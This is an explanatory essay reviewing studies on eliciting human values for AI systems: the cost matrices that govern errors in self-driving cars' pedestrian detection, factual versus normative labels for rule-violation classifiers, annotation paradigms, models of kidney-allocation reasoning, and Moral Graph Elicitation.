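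This is right in principle, but it can't be the whole explanation. For people and road, the external group's ratio was 30 and the passenger group's was 10, so the external matrix should have been the more cautious of the two. The printed matrices suggest that the trouble lies with people and vehicles:

| Respondents | Person mistaken for vehicle | Vehicle mistaken for person | Ratio | Overlooked within 46.5 m |
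|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger perspective | 10^3.18 | 10^3.18 | 1.00 | 534 |
| Men | 10^3.17 | 10^3.24 | 0.85 | 550 |
| Women | 10^3.22 | 10^3.44 | 0.60 | 599 |
| External perspective | 10^3.14 | 10^3.50 | 0.44 | 607 |

Across the four rows, the lower the ratio, the more people the software overlooks. With the external group's costs, a patch that is either a person or a vehicle has to be about 70% likely to be a person before the software reports a person, instead of the usual 50%. Such patches must be common in a city, because people sit on bicycles and stand half hidden behind parked cars. Four rows are too few to prove this explanation, and the researchers didn't test it, but it fits the results better than high costs in general.

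If it is correct, the result is also less perverse than it looks, because the count of overlooked people includes cyclists whom the software reported as vehicles, and a car will usually brake for a vehicle too. The external group had said that mistaking a person for a vehicle is far less serious than mistaking a person for road, and the software's errors may largely reflect that judgment. The researchers didn't report how the software labelled each overlooked person, so readers can't tell whether they do.

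### Whether people understood the question

The psychological part of the study starts from the difference between acceptance and elicitation. Chan and colleagues write that developers also need AI to be "learning from users, their values and ways of thinking". Users need only an opinion of a car to accept or reject it, but to teach it they have to understand enough of how it works for the software to interpret their answers as they intended.

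At the end of the survey, 412 people rated its difficulty from 1, very simple, to 5, extremely complicated. The average was 3.04, close to "challenging", with a standard deviation of 0.88. About a fifth of respondents gave no rating. They would include anyone who gave up before the end, so the true average may be higher.

The researchers attribute the difficulty to cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on limited working memory. Part of the load came from the subject. For each picture, respondents had to imagine five mistakes and what might follow from each, and one complained that "too many details go into a decision". The rest came from the form of the survey. People had trouble with the sliders and the unfamiliar unit, and one suggested that "School grades or grading from 1 to 10 would be easier". Overloaded people may fall back on crude rules of thumb, and may put so much effort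 into working the sliders that they have little left for deciding how bad the mistake would be.

Some respondents learned as they went along. One wrote that people don't understand some questions "until one answers the same question several times". With about ten answers per person, a few practice answers could make up a large share of the data, and they counted as much as the rest in the averages. The researchers suspected a training effect but didn't report whether later answers differed from earlier ones.

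Another comment shows how a respondent can answer a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. This person thought confusions between objects were less serious because the car "should be programmed to swerve in any case". That answer relies on a guess about the car's path-planning software, which the survey didn't describe. If the guess is wrong, the person's judgment of how serious the error is will be wrong too, even if it reflects a sincere value.

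One respondent wrote, "I struggled to empathize with an AI," and asked what information it gets from dynamic objects. A person recognises a pedestrian in the photograph at a glance and may find it absurd that anyone could mistake her for road. But the network has only probabilities computed from pixels, and according to Chan and colleagues even experts can't fully follow how it arrives at them. A simpler survey would be easier to answer but would give people less information about what they are setting. The researchers had to compromise between the two, and don't claim to have found the right balance.

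The researchers expected the difficulty to vary between people. Those who knew something about AI would have more attention left for the judgement, and those who were used to computers would be less distracted by the sliders. The researchers use the Technology Acceptance Model to suggest that people who found the survey hard to use may have engaged with it less. They also cite evidence that women tend to be more anxious about computers than men and less confident in using them. The gap between how serious women and men judged the errors to be could therefore partly reflect the interface rather than their values, and the study can't separate the two.

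### The trolley problem and the choice of a cost matrix

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers disagree about whether this is relevant to self-driving cars. Chan and colleagues address this by separating two stages. In the first, developers choose a cost matrix, knowing only probabilities and not which cyclist the software will fail to recognize. Only the second stage, when the software mistakes a particular cyclist on a particular street for road, resembles the trolley problem.

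The software can't output anything without a decision rule, so developers make this choice whether or not a dilemma ever occurs. The objection that trolley cases are too rare on real roads to matter therefore doesn't apply to the cost matrix. A critic might reply that all sensible matrices would give the same results. The counts of overlooked people don't support that, although the near-identical pictures seem to.

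A second, more serious objection is that developers have to reason about risks, whereas in the trolley problem everyone knows what each option will lead to. Manufacturers may also have special duties, for example to their passengers. Chan and colleagues accept that this weakens surveys like theirs, because people are not good at reasoning with probabilities. Their own respondents probably didn't foresee that raising costs in general could lead to more missed people. They propose showing respondents a bird's-eye diagram of which people the car would overlook under the costs they had chosen. Respondents could then revise costs that had effects they didn't want. However, they would also be judging the outcomes of a particular network and set of streets, so their answers might not carry over to another car.

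### What official guidelines allow

The researchers also compared the choice with the 2017 rules of a German government ethics commission. Rule 7 requires cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people, which supports penalizing mistakes about humans more heavily. Rule 5 calls for "as little risk as possible" to vulnerable road users. A car could satisfy the literal wording by braking for every shadow, and Chan and colleagues object that the commission calls for minimal risk where several values really have to be balanced. Usability is one of these values, and it has moral weight because a car that nobody can use won't prevent any accidents.

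Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another. The commission argues that nobody can standardise such decisions in advance and, on Kantian grounds, that an outside decision about whose life to give up would take away that person's right to moral self-determination. But the same rule allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries, provided that it lowers the risk to every road user equally. On this reading, developers may choose a matrix because it reduces injuries overall, but may not build one from judgements about which person to hit. The equal-risk condition is harder to meet, because a car that brakes more often for possible pedestrians moves some risk to its passengers and to the drivers behind. The study did not measure injuries to either group.

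A European Commission expert group went further in its 2020 report, allowing cars to behave differently around vulnerable groups, such as wheelchair users, to correct existing inequalities in who gets hurt. It also asked for public deliberation about what is acceptable. Respondents to this survey couldn't ask for such protection because the software had no class for wheelchair users.

Even a perfect survey would show only what people think, which may be wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that a majority could discriminate against a minority, that using a different matrix for each region might lead to moral relativism, and that an organised group could answer in bad faith to distort the result. They cite the Moral Machine, a much larger survey about trolley-like cases, mainly for such warnings.

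Their positive argument for asking people comes from the philosopher Jason Millar. He imagines a car approaching a tunnel when a child runs into its path. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar compares this with decisions at the end of life, where doctors need a patient's informed consent and may not choose for them, and concludes that engineers shouldn't make the choice either. The comparison works best for a passenger willing to accept a risk to herself, and much less well for one who would rather hit the child, since the child hasn't consented to anything. It gives people a reason to want a say, but doesn't settle how much of a say passengers should have over what happens to pedestrians.

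### What the industry made of it

Two of the ten authors worked for Volkswagen companies, Fabian Hüger at Volkswagen and Peter Schlicht at its software company, CARIAD. Volkswagen had also partly funded the 2019 study by Chan and colleagues. The published survey article declares no conflict of interest, but its industry comments are not an outside review.

According to the comments, a manufacturer might want such a survey because an international safety standard for road vehicles defines a risk as unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the given context. To avoid unreasonable risk, engineers therefore need to know what society accepts, and asking people is one way to find out. The comments call the approach a possible candidate for the design process because it detected more pedestrians while false positives stayed at almost the same level. This description is favourable,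 since false human pixels rose by 36%.

They add that manufacturers would have to judge how an error affects the whole car, because a good path planner can make up for some camera errors, and that respondents would have to understand their task clearly. They also suggest it might be better to ask people what they see in a picture than what they expect a robot to see, which would remove some of the guesswork about machines.

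Chan and colleagues neither recommend nor advise against using their matrices. As of October 2026, the survey has no known replication, and no manufacturer, regulator or standards body is known to have used its results.

*Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) derived the categories that a car should distinguish from legal, safety and perception requirements, and discussed how severe it would be to confuse them. It relied on argument rather than asking the public, and its conclusions still need validation. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) asked people to rate the risk in real-world videos. The average rating was 4.01 when a clip stopped 0.4 seconds before a minor accident and 4.61 when viewers saw the whole clip. Ratings depended more on how dangerous an accident would be (regression weight 0.770)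 than on how likely it was (0.299).

In the clips that stopped early, errors by the car's vision software affected viewers' ratings of both the likelihood and the danger of an accident. This matters when collecting confusion costs because the decision rule already multiplies each cost by a probability from the network. If a respondent calls a mistake very serious partly because it seems likely, the software would count the likelihood twice.

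## Asking labellers for facts or for verdicts

Confusion costs apply to probabilities that a network learned from labels, and the wording of a labelling question can also introduce a value judgement. For example, a labeller looking at a photograph of someone in an office can answer "is this skirt short?", which gives a *factual label*, or "does this outfit violate the dress code?", which gives a *normative label*, or verdict. If the dress code bans only short skirts, both questions should get the same answer.

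As a shortcut, developers who want software to detect rule-breaking therefore often ask labellers only whether certain features are present. They then use a line of code to reach the verdict, such as one that marks an outfit as breaking the rule if the skirt is short. Labellers needn't know the rule, and developers can reuse labels collected for another purpose. If the rule changes, they rewrite one line instead of hiring labellers again.

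Factual questions are also used to reduce disagreement between labellers, though they don't always remove it. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) found that its readers disagreed about where one label ended and the next began, so it replaced each label with factual questions and derived the label mechanically from the answers. In this tiny pilot, the two annotators still left seven disagreements for a third reader to settle. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for AI moderation of images with text, uses a more elaborate version that splits written policies into single rules and the relations between them, such as one rule overriding another.

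### Four invented codes

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether the shortcut reproduces the verdicts people give when asked directly. They wrote four short codes after looking at real ones. An item broke a code if it had any of three features.

| Setting | Features that break the code |
|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school) | high skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
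| Meals (school) | high sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pets (dogs in an apartment building) | large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
| Comments (online forum) | negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments and recruited labellers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. One group answered three yes-or-no questions about the features of each item and was never told that there was a rule. If a labeller answered yes to any question, the researchers recorded that labeller as having found a violation. Another group read the code, said whether each item violated it, and marked which features justified the answer. Twenty people from each group labelled each item, and nobody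 worked in both groups for the same code.

Under all four codes, inferring violations from labellers' factual answers produced more violations than asking labellers for verdicts. The share of labellers whose factual answers implied a violation differed from the share who declared one by an average of about 10 percentage points per item for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets.

Those averages ignore the direction of each difference, so they partly reflect chance. Two groups of 20 people answering the *same* question about an evenly disputed item would typically differ by 12 or 13 points. Averages that keep the direction are more reliable, because chance differences cancel out over 2,000 items. By that measure, the factual share was higher by less than 8 points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets.

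The researchers also tested each item separately. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, with the other two settings in between. Among contentious meals, where at least 20% of the factual labels disagreed with the rest, the groups differed on 63.32%. Up to 5% of items could show a significant difference by chance. The result for meals is far above that, but the result for comments is no evidence that the groups treated any particular comment differently.

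Even a modest gap between factual labels and verdicts can reverse a decision. Suppose 20 people look at a photograph of a skirt and 12 of them (60%) call it short. Another 20 see the same photograph along with a dress code that bans short skirts, and 9 of them (45%) say the outfit violates it. If the majority decides, the outfit breaks the code according to the factual labels but not according to the verdicts. This photograph wouldn't count among the significantly different items, because a difference of 12 to 9 could easily arise by chance. The percentages above can therefore miss many items whose majority label changes.

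### What the labels did to trained models

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text models on each kind of label. They tested every model against the verdicts on the 30% of items they had held out. Under all four codes, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and made more false accusations.

The researchers compared the loss with the effects of damaging the training data in other ways. Switching from verdicts to factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the data. Using verdicts also helped more than using a larger model. Trained on factual labels about comments, the larger model was 2.12% more accurate than the smaller one, whereas training the smaller one on verdicts improved its accuracy by 5.54%. However, the comment models varied a good deal between training runs, and their accuracy gap didn't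 pass every significance test.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the people who judged directly, which puts a model trained on factual labels at a disadvantage. Someone who thinks rules should apply strictly might say that this model was right and the lenient labellers were wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that these systems are meant to automate the judgements people reach, and that their labellers weren't obviously making errors. They also point out that courts don't usually ask juries to report their findings of fact before giving a verdict. But they leave open whether people *should* settle the facts first. The experiment shows that using factual labels instead of direct judgements changes the verdicts, but people still have to decide which verdicts they want.

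### Why the answers might differ

Balagopalan and colleagues gave a third group of labellers the factual questions along with a reason for asking, such as finding out whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", and the gap between facts and verdicts remained. This tested whether the gap arose because the people who gave verdicts knew more about the context. "High skin exposure" could mean one thing at the office and another at a party, and only the labellers who had read the code knew which setting to imagine. For meals and pets, the added context made no significant difference to the factual answers, and for comments it raised the share of significantly different items from about 4% to 10%.

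They also checked whether the word "violation" had put people off. If labellers were merely reluctant to answer yes, they should report more violations when asked whether an item *complies* with the code. The change of wording made no significant difference. Whether people gave their verdict before or after marking the features also made no significant difference. The order could have mattered, because earlier psychological studies had found that people adjust their view of the facts to suit a verdict they are forming. Both checks used only part of the data, so they could have missed small effects.

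Some of the gap may arise because labellers have three chances to make a mistake when they judge three features, but only one when they give a single verdict. A labeller who wrongly says yes to each feature 5% of the time will produce a false violation for about 14% of innocent items. This can't explain the whole gap, because for 11 of the 12 features compared individually, people were less likely to mark the feature as present when they were also judging a violation.

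Another possible explanation is that people judge by a rule's purpose as well as its wording. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments in which someone walks in wearing brand new shoes where the rule's text forbids it but its purpose doesn't. A labeller might likewise decide that the pet code wasn't meant for a large but placid dog. The checks by Balagopalan and colleagues don't rule this out. But judging by purpose can also lead people to fault someone who followed a rule's wording, so it doesn't by itself explain why the verdicts were mostly more lenient.

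Balagopalan and colleagues propose that labellers give people the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong verdict may harm someone, while a wrong answer about a fact only misdescribes the world. By the threshold formula for confusion costs, a person who thinks a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation should declare a violation only when at least 67% sure. Gillian Hadfield, one of the researchers, said in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that the team hadn't tested what goes on in people's minds and that doing so would make a great follow-up study.

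The pattern across the four codes doesn't fit this proposal well. If people were mainly afraid of harming someone, we might expect the largest gaps for clothing and comments, where a verdict falls directly on the person who wore or wrote something. Those gaps were the smallest, and meals, where the verdict is on a plate of food, had one of the largest. The features may differ too much for a fair comparison, since "high sugar content" is hard to judge from a photograph and leaves a lot of room for doubt. Giving the benefit of the doubt therefore remains a plausible guess.

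*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) offers some indirect support. It found that people tend to prefer restraint when responding to someone else's breach of a norm, while language models were more punitive. But this finding is about how to respond to a breach, whereas the labellers were deciding whether one had occurred.

### Moving the threshold

If a model trained on factual labels reports too many violations, developers could raise its threshold for reporting one. Suppose the share of labellers who judge that something breaks a rule were always 15 points below the share who say it has the feature the rule prohibits. Developers could then raise the threshold from 50% to 65%, and the skirt that 60% of people called short would be allowed again. They wouldn't have to retrain the model, and they would need only enough verdicts to measure the 15-point gap.

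Balagopalan and colleagues report that the gap persists over a range of thresholds. They seem to have used the same threshold for both kinds of label, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if developers changed only the factual threshold. Their item-by-item plots, which show the verdict shares for items grouped by factual share, are more informative. If the gap were constant, the points would lie along a line, but they are scattered, and many fall outside the range expected from the factual share.

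In a hypothetical case, 60% of people call each of two skirts short. When asked whether each skirt breaks the dress code, 55% say the first does and 25% say the second does. A majority vote on that question would prohibit only the first skirt. A threshold on the share of people who call a skirt short can't produce this result, because the share is the same for both skirts. Both would be prohibited at a threshold of 50% and allowed at 65%.

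The benefit of the doubt could itself produce this sort of scatter. With the first skirt, the labellers may have disagreed about what "short" means, with 12 sure that it was short and 8 sure that it wasn't, so a little extra caution would change few minds. With the second, all 20 may have found the skirt borderline, and the 12 who called it short only leaned that way, so the same caution would make most of them acquit. The factual labels show 12 yeses in both cases because they don't record how sure each labeller was.

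Some of the scatter is noise, however. If 60% of all possible labellers would call a skirt short, the share in a group of 20 will often be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The range on the plots allows for this in the factual labels but not in the verdicts, which also come from only 20 people. More points would therefore fall outside it by chance than the usual one in twenty. I think a higher threshold would remove a good part of the excess accusations, especially for meals and pets, where the gap ran mostly in one direction. It would still get individual items wrong, and we can't tell from the plots how many.

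Developers need some verdicts anyway to find the right threshold. They could also train the model further on these verdicts, which Balagopalan and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy. Unlike a new threshold, further training can change which items the model ranks worst.

### Personal opinions and written guidelines

Developers also have to decide whose standard labellers should apply. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches to subjective language tasks such as detecting hate speech. In the *descriptive* approach, labellers give their own beliefs, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. In the *prescriptive* approach, they set their beliefs aside and apply one view, which the dataset's creators set out in guidelines. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in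 general, but they argue that developers who don't choose get labels that neither represent the range of opinion properly nor follow one standard consistently.

They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement, but works for more than two labellers.

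| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

Labellers who were asked about "the criteria" but given only a short definition, without the detailed guidelines, disagreed as much as those who gave their personal feelings. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about, so the labellers with the short definition were probably using their own standards too.

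If labellers disagree when applying guidelines, someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and developers can fix either problem. If labellers disagree when giving their own beliefs, the disagreement may be what researchers wanted to measure, or it may come from carelessness, and researchers can't tell which from the labels alone. High agreement doesn't make a label right, since 20 people can consistently apply a guideline that most of the public would reject.

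Balagopalan and colleagues say that both approaches collect factual labels, because the labellers assess what a post is like and don't directly judge whether it breaks a policy. This is debatable for the labellers who had detailed guidelines. Saying that a post meets the criteria for hate speech comes close to a verdict, although nobody had told these labellers that their answers would have consequences.

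The invented codes were also more like the short definition than the detailed guidelines. They banned short skirts without saying how short. If the dress code had specified a hem more than 10 centimetres above the knee, labellers' factual answers and verdicts might have differed less. Neither study tested this, which is a pity, because better guidelines would be an attractive way to reduce the difference.

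### How far the result carries

The codes were invented, and no real dog's home depended on the verdicts. People whose verdicts have real consequences might be more lenient than these labellers, or harsher if they also had to answer for the violations they missed. All the labellers lived in the United States or Canada and came from one crowdwork platform. Balagopalan and colleagues want to see whether the result holds for experts and other groups.

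The researchers also picked items in which at least one feature could arguably be present. This makes sense for studying disagreement, but a real forum contains many harmless comments that everyone agrees on, so the average gap there would probably be smaller. They filled the groups by releasing batches of work one after another, which is a weaker method than assigning each person at random. They report that the gap remained when they controlled for age and gender, which they knew for only some of the labellers.

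As of October 2026, the experiment has no known direct replication or published challenge. Related work supports the broader point that the form of a question affects the trained model. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned people to five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language, then trained a model on each set of answers. The versions led to considerable differences in how much the labellers flagged and in what the models predicted. The form of the question can also matter for AI judges. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), the judges tested found a rule violated less often when they received it with the full set of rules than when they received it alone.

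Verdicts also depend on the question labellers are asked. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the Palestine-Israel conflict. Ten Arab annotators judged each post, once by Facebook's written standards and once by their own opinion. About 60% saw no violation of the standards, but 71% thought the post needed no moderation. Some of them evidently thought a post broke the rules but should have stayed up. The posts came from users who had chosen to share them, so these percentages don't describe Facebook's deletions in general. Still, asking people what the rules forbid isn't a safe way for a developer to learn what they would remove.

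### Choosing the question

Whether to ask labellers for facts or verdicts depends on how the software will use the labels. If the model's output is a verdict on whether something breaks a rule, as when it flags an outfit or deletes a comment, developers should train it on verdicts from people who have read the rule.

A car's camera software is different, because a cost matrix can add the caution later. Its labellers should record whether the dark shape is a person. If they were asked "should the car brake for this?", they would probably lean towards yes, since the harmful mistake here is a wrong *no*. The decision rule would then add the public's caution to theirs, so caution would be counted twice.

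Developers who want verdicts can make the consequences explicit. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), a study of filters that remove harmful text, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and answered "Would you remove this document?" instead of rating toxicity. They could also describe the harms of keeping and of removing it. They agreed on 85% of the sentences (kappa 0.46), so the question didn't eliminate disagreement, but it made them weigh both kinds of mistake.

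Each item also needs several labellers. Suppose 45% of people would say that an outfit breaks the dress code. A single labeller will record a violation 45% of the time, and a majority of three will do so 43% of the time, which is barely an improvement. With 20 labellers, the chance that a majority records a violation falls to 25%. Balagopalan and colleagues note that many large, widely used datasets have only a handful of labels per item.

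Cost is a weaker reason not to collect verdicts than it may seem, at least for simple rules. The three groups of crowdworkers together cost between about $5,100 and $7,100 per code before tax, so 20 verdicts on each of 2,000 items cost roughly $2,000. Verdicts took longer than factual labels and cost slightly more. Doctors or lawyers would charge much more.

People who buy a finished model can at least test it on verdicts from the setting where they will use it. Balagopalan and colleagues call this the simplest intervention. Testing it on factual labels would hide the problem, because those labels would contain the same surplus of violations as the training data, and the model would score well for reproducing it.

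Buyers also need to know what the labellers were asked. Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to publish the labelling prompt and to warn users if a model learned from factual labels. Such records are often missing. One expert interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) said datasets sometimes lack information about how people annotated them. The audit *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) had to write its own category definitions before checking the labels in a collection of document images, because the collection came without annotation guidelines.

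*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) goes further, proposing that labellers record which guideline they relied on for each item. If 9 people say an outfit breaks the dress code, developers could see whether they objected to the skirt or the slogan on the shirt. As with the shortcut, verdicts would come with reasons, but these would be the labellers' own.

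## Learning how people reason as well as what they choose

Two people can agree on every case so far and disagree on the next because they chose for different reasons. Suppose two people each choose which of two patients should get a donated kidney. The first always picks the patient who would gain more years of life. The second puts patients with dependants first, and compares years only if both patients have dependants or neither does.

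| Case | Patient A | Patient B | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 years, two dependants | 8 years, none | A | A |
| 2 | 12 years, none | 5 years, none | A | A |
| 3 | 6 years, none | 14 years, one dependant | B | B |
| 4 | 10 years, one dependant | 20 years, none | B | A |

After three cases, the two people have given the same answers. If software trained on those answers has learned the rule "more years", it will give the fourth kidney to B, which the second person would think wrong. Developers could discover the difference by asking about case 4, but only if they already suspected that dependants mattered. They might have discovered it after case 1 by asking the second person why she chose A.

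### Twenty people and three pairs of patients

Case 4 resembles a comparison from an interview study by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* They interviewed 20 members of the American public online between January and July 2024, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was designing rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between two patients in each of three pairs and explained their choices aloud.

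The profiles gave six facts about each patient: years of life they would gain, number of dependants, level of obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting list, and number of serious crimes committed. The first pair was different for each participant, and its two patients differed only on two facts that the participant had called relevant, with each fact favouring a different patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers when they saw a pair again. Participants split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

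In the last pair, patient A had a dependant and would gain 10 years, while patient B had no dependants and would gain 20. One participant chose B for the extra years. Another chose A because 10 years could let a parent see a child grow into a young adult. A third thought most of the facts cancelled out and chose A for having waited longer. The second and third participants gave the same answer, but would probably have disagreed if A had joined the list more recently than B.

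People also had different reasons for caring about the same fact. Some participants counted past smoking or drinking because it might predict how well a patient would look after a new kidney, and others because they held patients responsible for their own illness. Software could learn from either group that smoking counts against a patient. But if the patient quit smoking years ago, only the second group still has much reason to count it.

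Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview. One first said working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their decision.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Much of the research on modelling moral judgements gives each patient a score:

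score = w₁ × years gained + w₂ × dependants + w₃ × years waiting + …

Researchers fit the weights w₁, w₂ and so on to a person's choices, so that the patients she chose tend to score higher than those she rejected. Such a model is easy to inspect, and it matches some of what participants described. Several gave each patient points, and many ranked the facts by importance. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighing the facts was closest to their own. They could say which facts weighed more, but not how much more.

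Participants' explanations of particular choices were harder to fit to a weighted sum. Half of the participants applied thresholds to the facts or transformed them in some other way. Three cared only whether a patient had any dependants, not how many. In a weighted sum, the second dependant adds as much as the first, so no value of w₂ suits these three. Four participants considered waiting time important only once it reached about five to ten years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live that long on average. Sometimes one fact changed the importance of another. For example, two participants said that child dependants matter only if the patient or the children are young.

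Engineers can fix much of this by changing the inputs. They can replace the number of dependants with a 1 for any dependants and a 0 for none, and add a separate input for young children. The model is still a weighted sum, but engineers have to know which inputs to create, and the right inputs differ from person to person. Keswani and colleagues therefore argue for modelling each person separately.

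One rule from the interviews is harder to repair. A participant put years of life first, and looked at dependants only if the patients' years were close. Suppose "close" means within three years, and there are three patients:

- Anna would gain 10 years and has two dependants.
- Ben would gain 12 years and has one.
- Cara would gain 14 years and has none.

Anna beats Ben, because their years are close and she has more dependants. Ben beats Cara for the same reason. But Cara beats Anna, because a gap of four years isn't close. No system that gives each patient one fixed score can follow this rule, however complicated its formula, because Anna's score would have to be higher than Ben's, Ben's higher than Cara's, and Cara's higher than Anna's. Software that compares two patients directly could follow it, though a hospital might prefer the score, which at least puts the patients in a consistent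 order.

Each interview included only three comparisons, so the interviews couldn't show whether anyone's choices would form such a circle. Keswani and colleagues didn't fit any models to the choices, so we don't know how often a weighted sum would have predicted the wrong patient. It might do well on easy pairs, where all the important facts favour the same patient and any sensible weights give the right answer. Some participants also mixed up how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. The study is good evidence that people *describe* their reasoning in ways a simple weighted sum can't represent, but weaker evidence about how much this affects predictions.

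### Preferences and the reasons behind them

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that choosing a better formula would not be enough, because a preference contains no information about what makes one option better than another. They call preference a "thin" concept, unlike "thick" ones such as honesty or helpfulness, which both describe and evaluate an action. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system that has learned only the preferences is unlikely to extend them to new options in ways that people would endorse.

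They also argue that people can't always put their values on a common scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better, and that they aren't equally good either. The most common model of imperfect human choice in AI research, the Boltzmann model, leaves no room for this. For two options it reduces to

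chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the option she values more. If she picks A half the time, the formula implies that she values A and B equally. In that case a small improvement to A, such as a slightly better job, should tip her towards it. But someone who can't compare poverty with political freedom will probably remain torn. A survey that forces her to choose will still record an answer, and the software will treat it as a preference.

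Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately. She then trades the values off where she is willing to, which may leave some pairs of options unranked, and finally decides. They offer this as a direction for research and haven't tested whether it predicts people's choices better.

Researchers still have good reason to learn from choices. People can choose without being able to explain why, so their choices may capture judgements that an interview would miss. Researchers can also test a model of someone's choices by checking whether it predicts her next ones. If two rules might explain her answers, they can look for a case, like the fourth one above, where the rules lead to different choices. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that a compact numerical summary of preferences is useful for guiding decisions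 in new situations. They object mainly to using one outside narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

The rule that turns a car's probabilities into a report is fairly close to such a narrow task. It multiplies each probability by a confusion cost, so it can't use people's reasons directly. If people refuse to say how much worse it is to miss a pedestrian than to brake for a shadow, the car will still use some ratio, probably the default. But developers can use reasons to check whether a number means what they think it means. In the survey by Chan and colleagues, for example, only a written comment revealed that one respondent had assumed the car would swerve anyway.

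### Moral Graph Elicitation

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a method for language models, called Moral Graph Elicitation, that developers could use to collect reasons from hundreds of people in a form that software can use. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. Someone looking for a restaurant to catch up with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the quiet reflects a value, because being open is just a practical requirement.

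They tried the method on 500 Americans who were representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The process took a median of 15 minutes and went as follows.

1. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.
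2. A chatbot built on the language model GPT-4 asked what an AI system should consider when replying. If the participant answered with a slogan, it asked what good thing the slogan protects, or about a time when the participant had lived by that value. It could also ask what a person they admire would pay attention to.
3. The chatbot summarised the answers on a "values card", which had a title, a short description and a list of things to attend to. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied, and 97% of them ended up with one.
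4. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser, answering yes, no or not sure.
5. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

When considering the girl's question, a person who began with "pro-choice" might end up with a card about helping her choose without imposing any other agenda, while someone who began with religious authority might end up with one about helping her find people with more life experience. The two slogans conflict, but a chatbot could act on both cards in the same conversation.

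The researchers used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to find the leading values for each situation. A value gets credit for each arrow pointing to it, and more credit if the arrow comes from a highly ranked value. If one participant thinks A is wiser than B and another thinks D is wiser than A, some of the support for A passes on to D.

In a follow-up survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. When the researchers showed people where their own value was in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair. The researchers also ran two exercises modelled on Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 method in which people submit short principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's. With similar samples, Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question, including whether people trusted the process. The two methods also produced different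 material, as the voting method had yielded principles such as "The AI should always do the right thing", which gives a chatbot very little help with the girl's question.

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted values that apply beyond the request that prompted them, so they asked each participant which cards would be wise to use for the request that participant had chosen. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards written for that request and 38.3% of those written for the other two. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise. It could also mean that the cards are too general to distinguish advice about an abortion from advice about homework, which would undermine the claim that they are more specific than principles. The software had also selected cards similar to the participant's own value, which may have reduced any difference.

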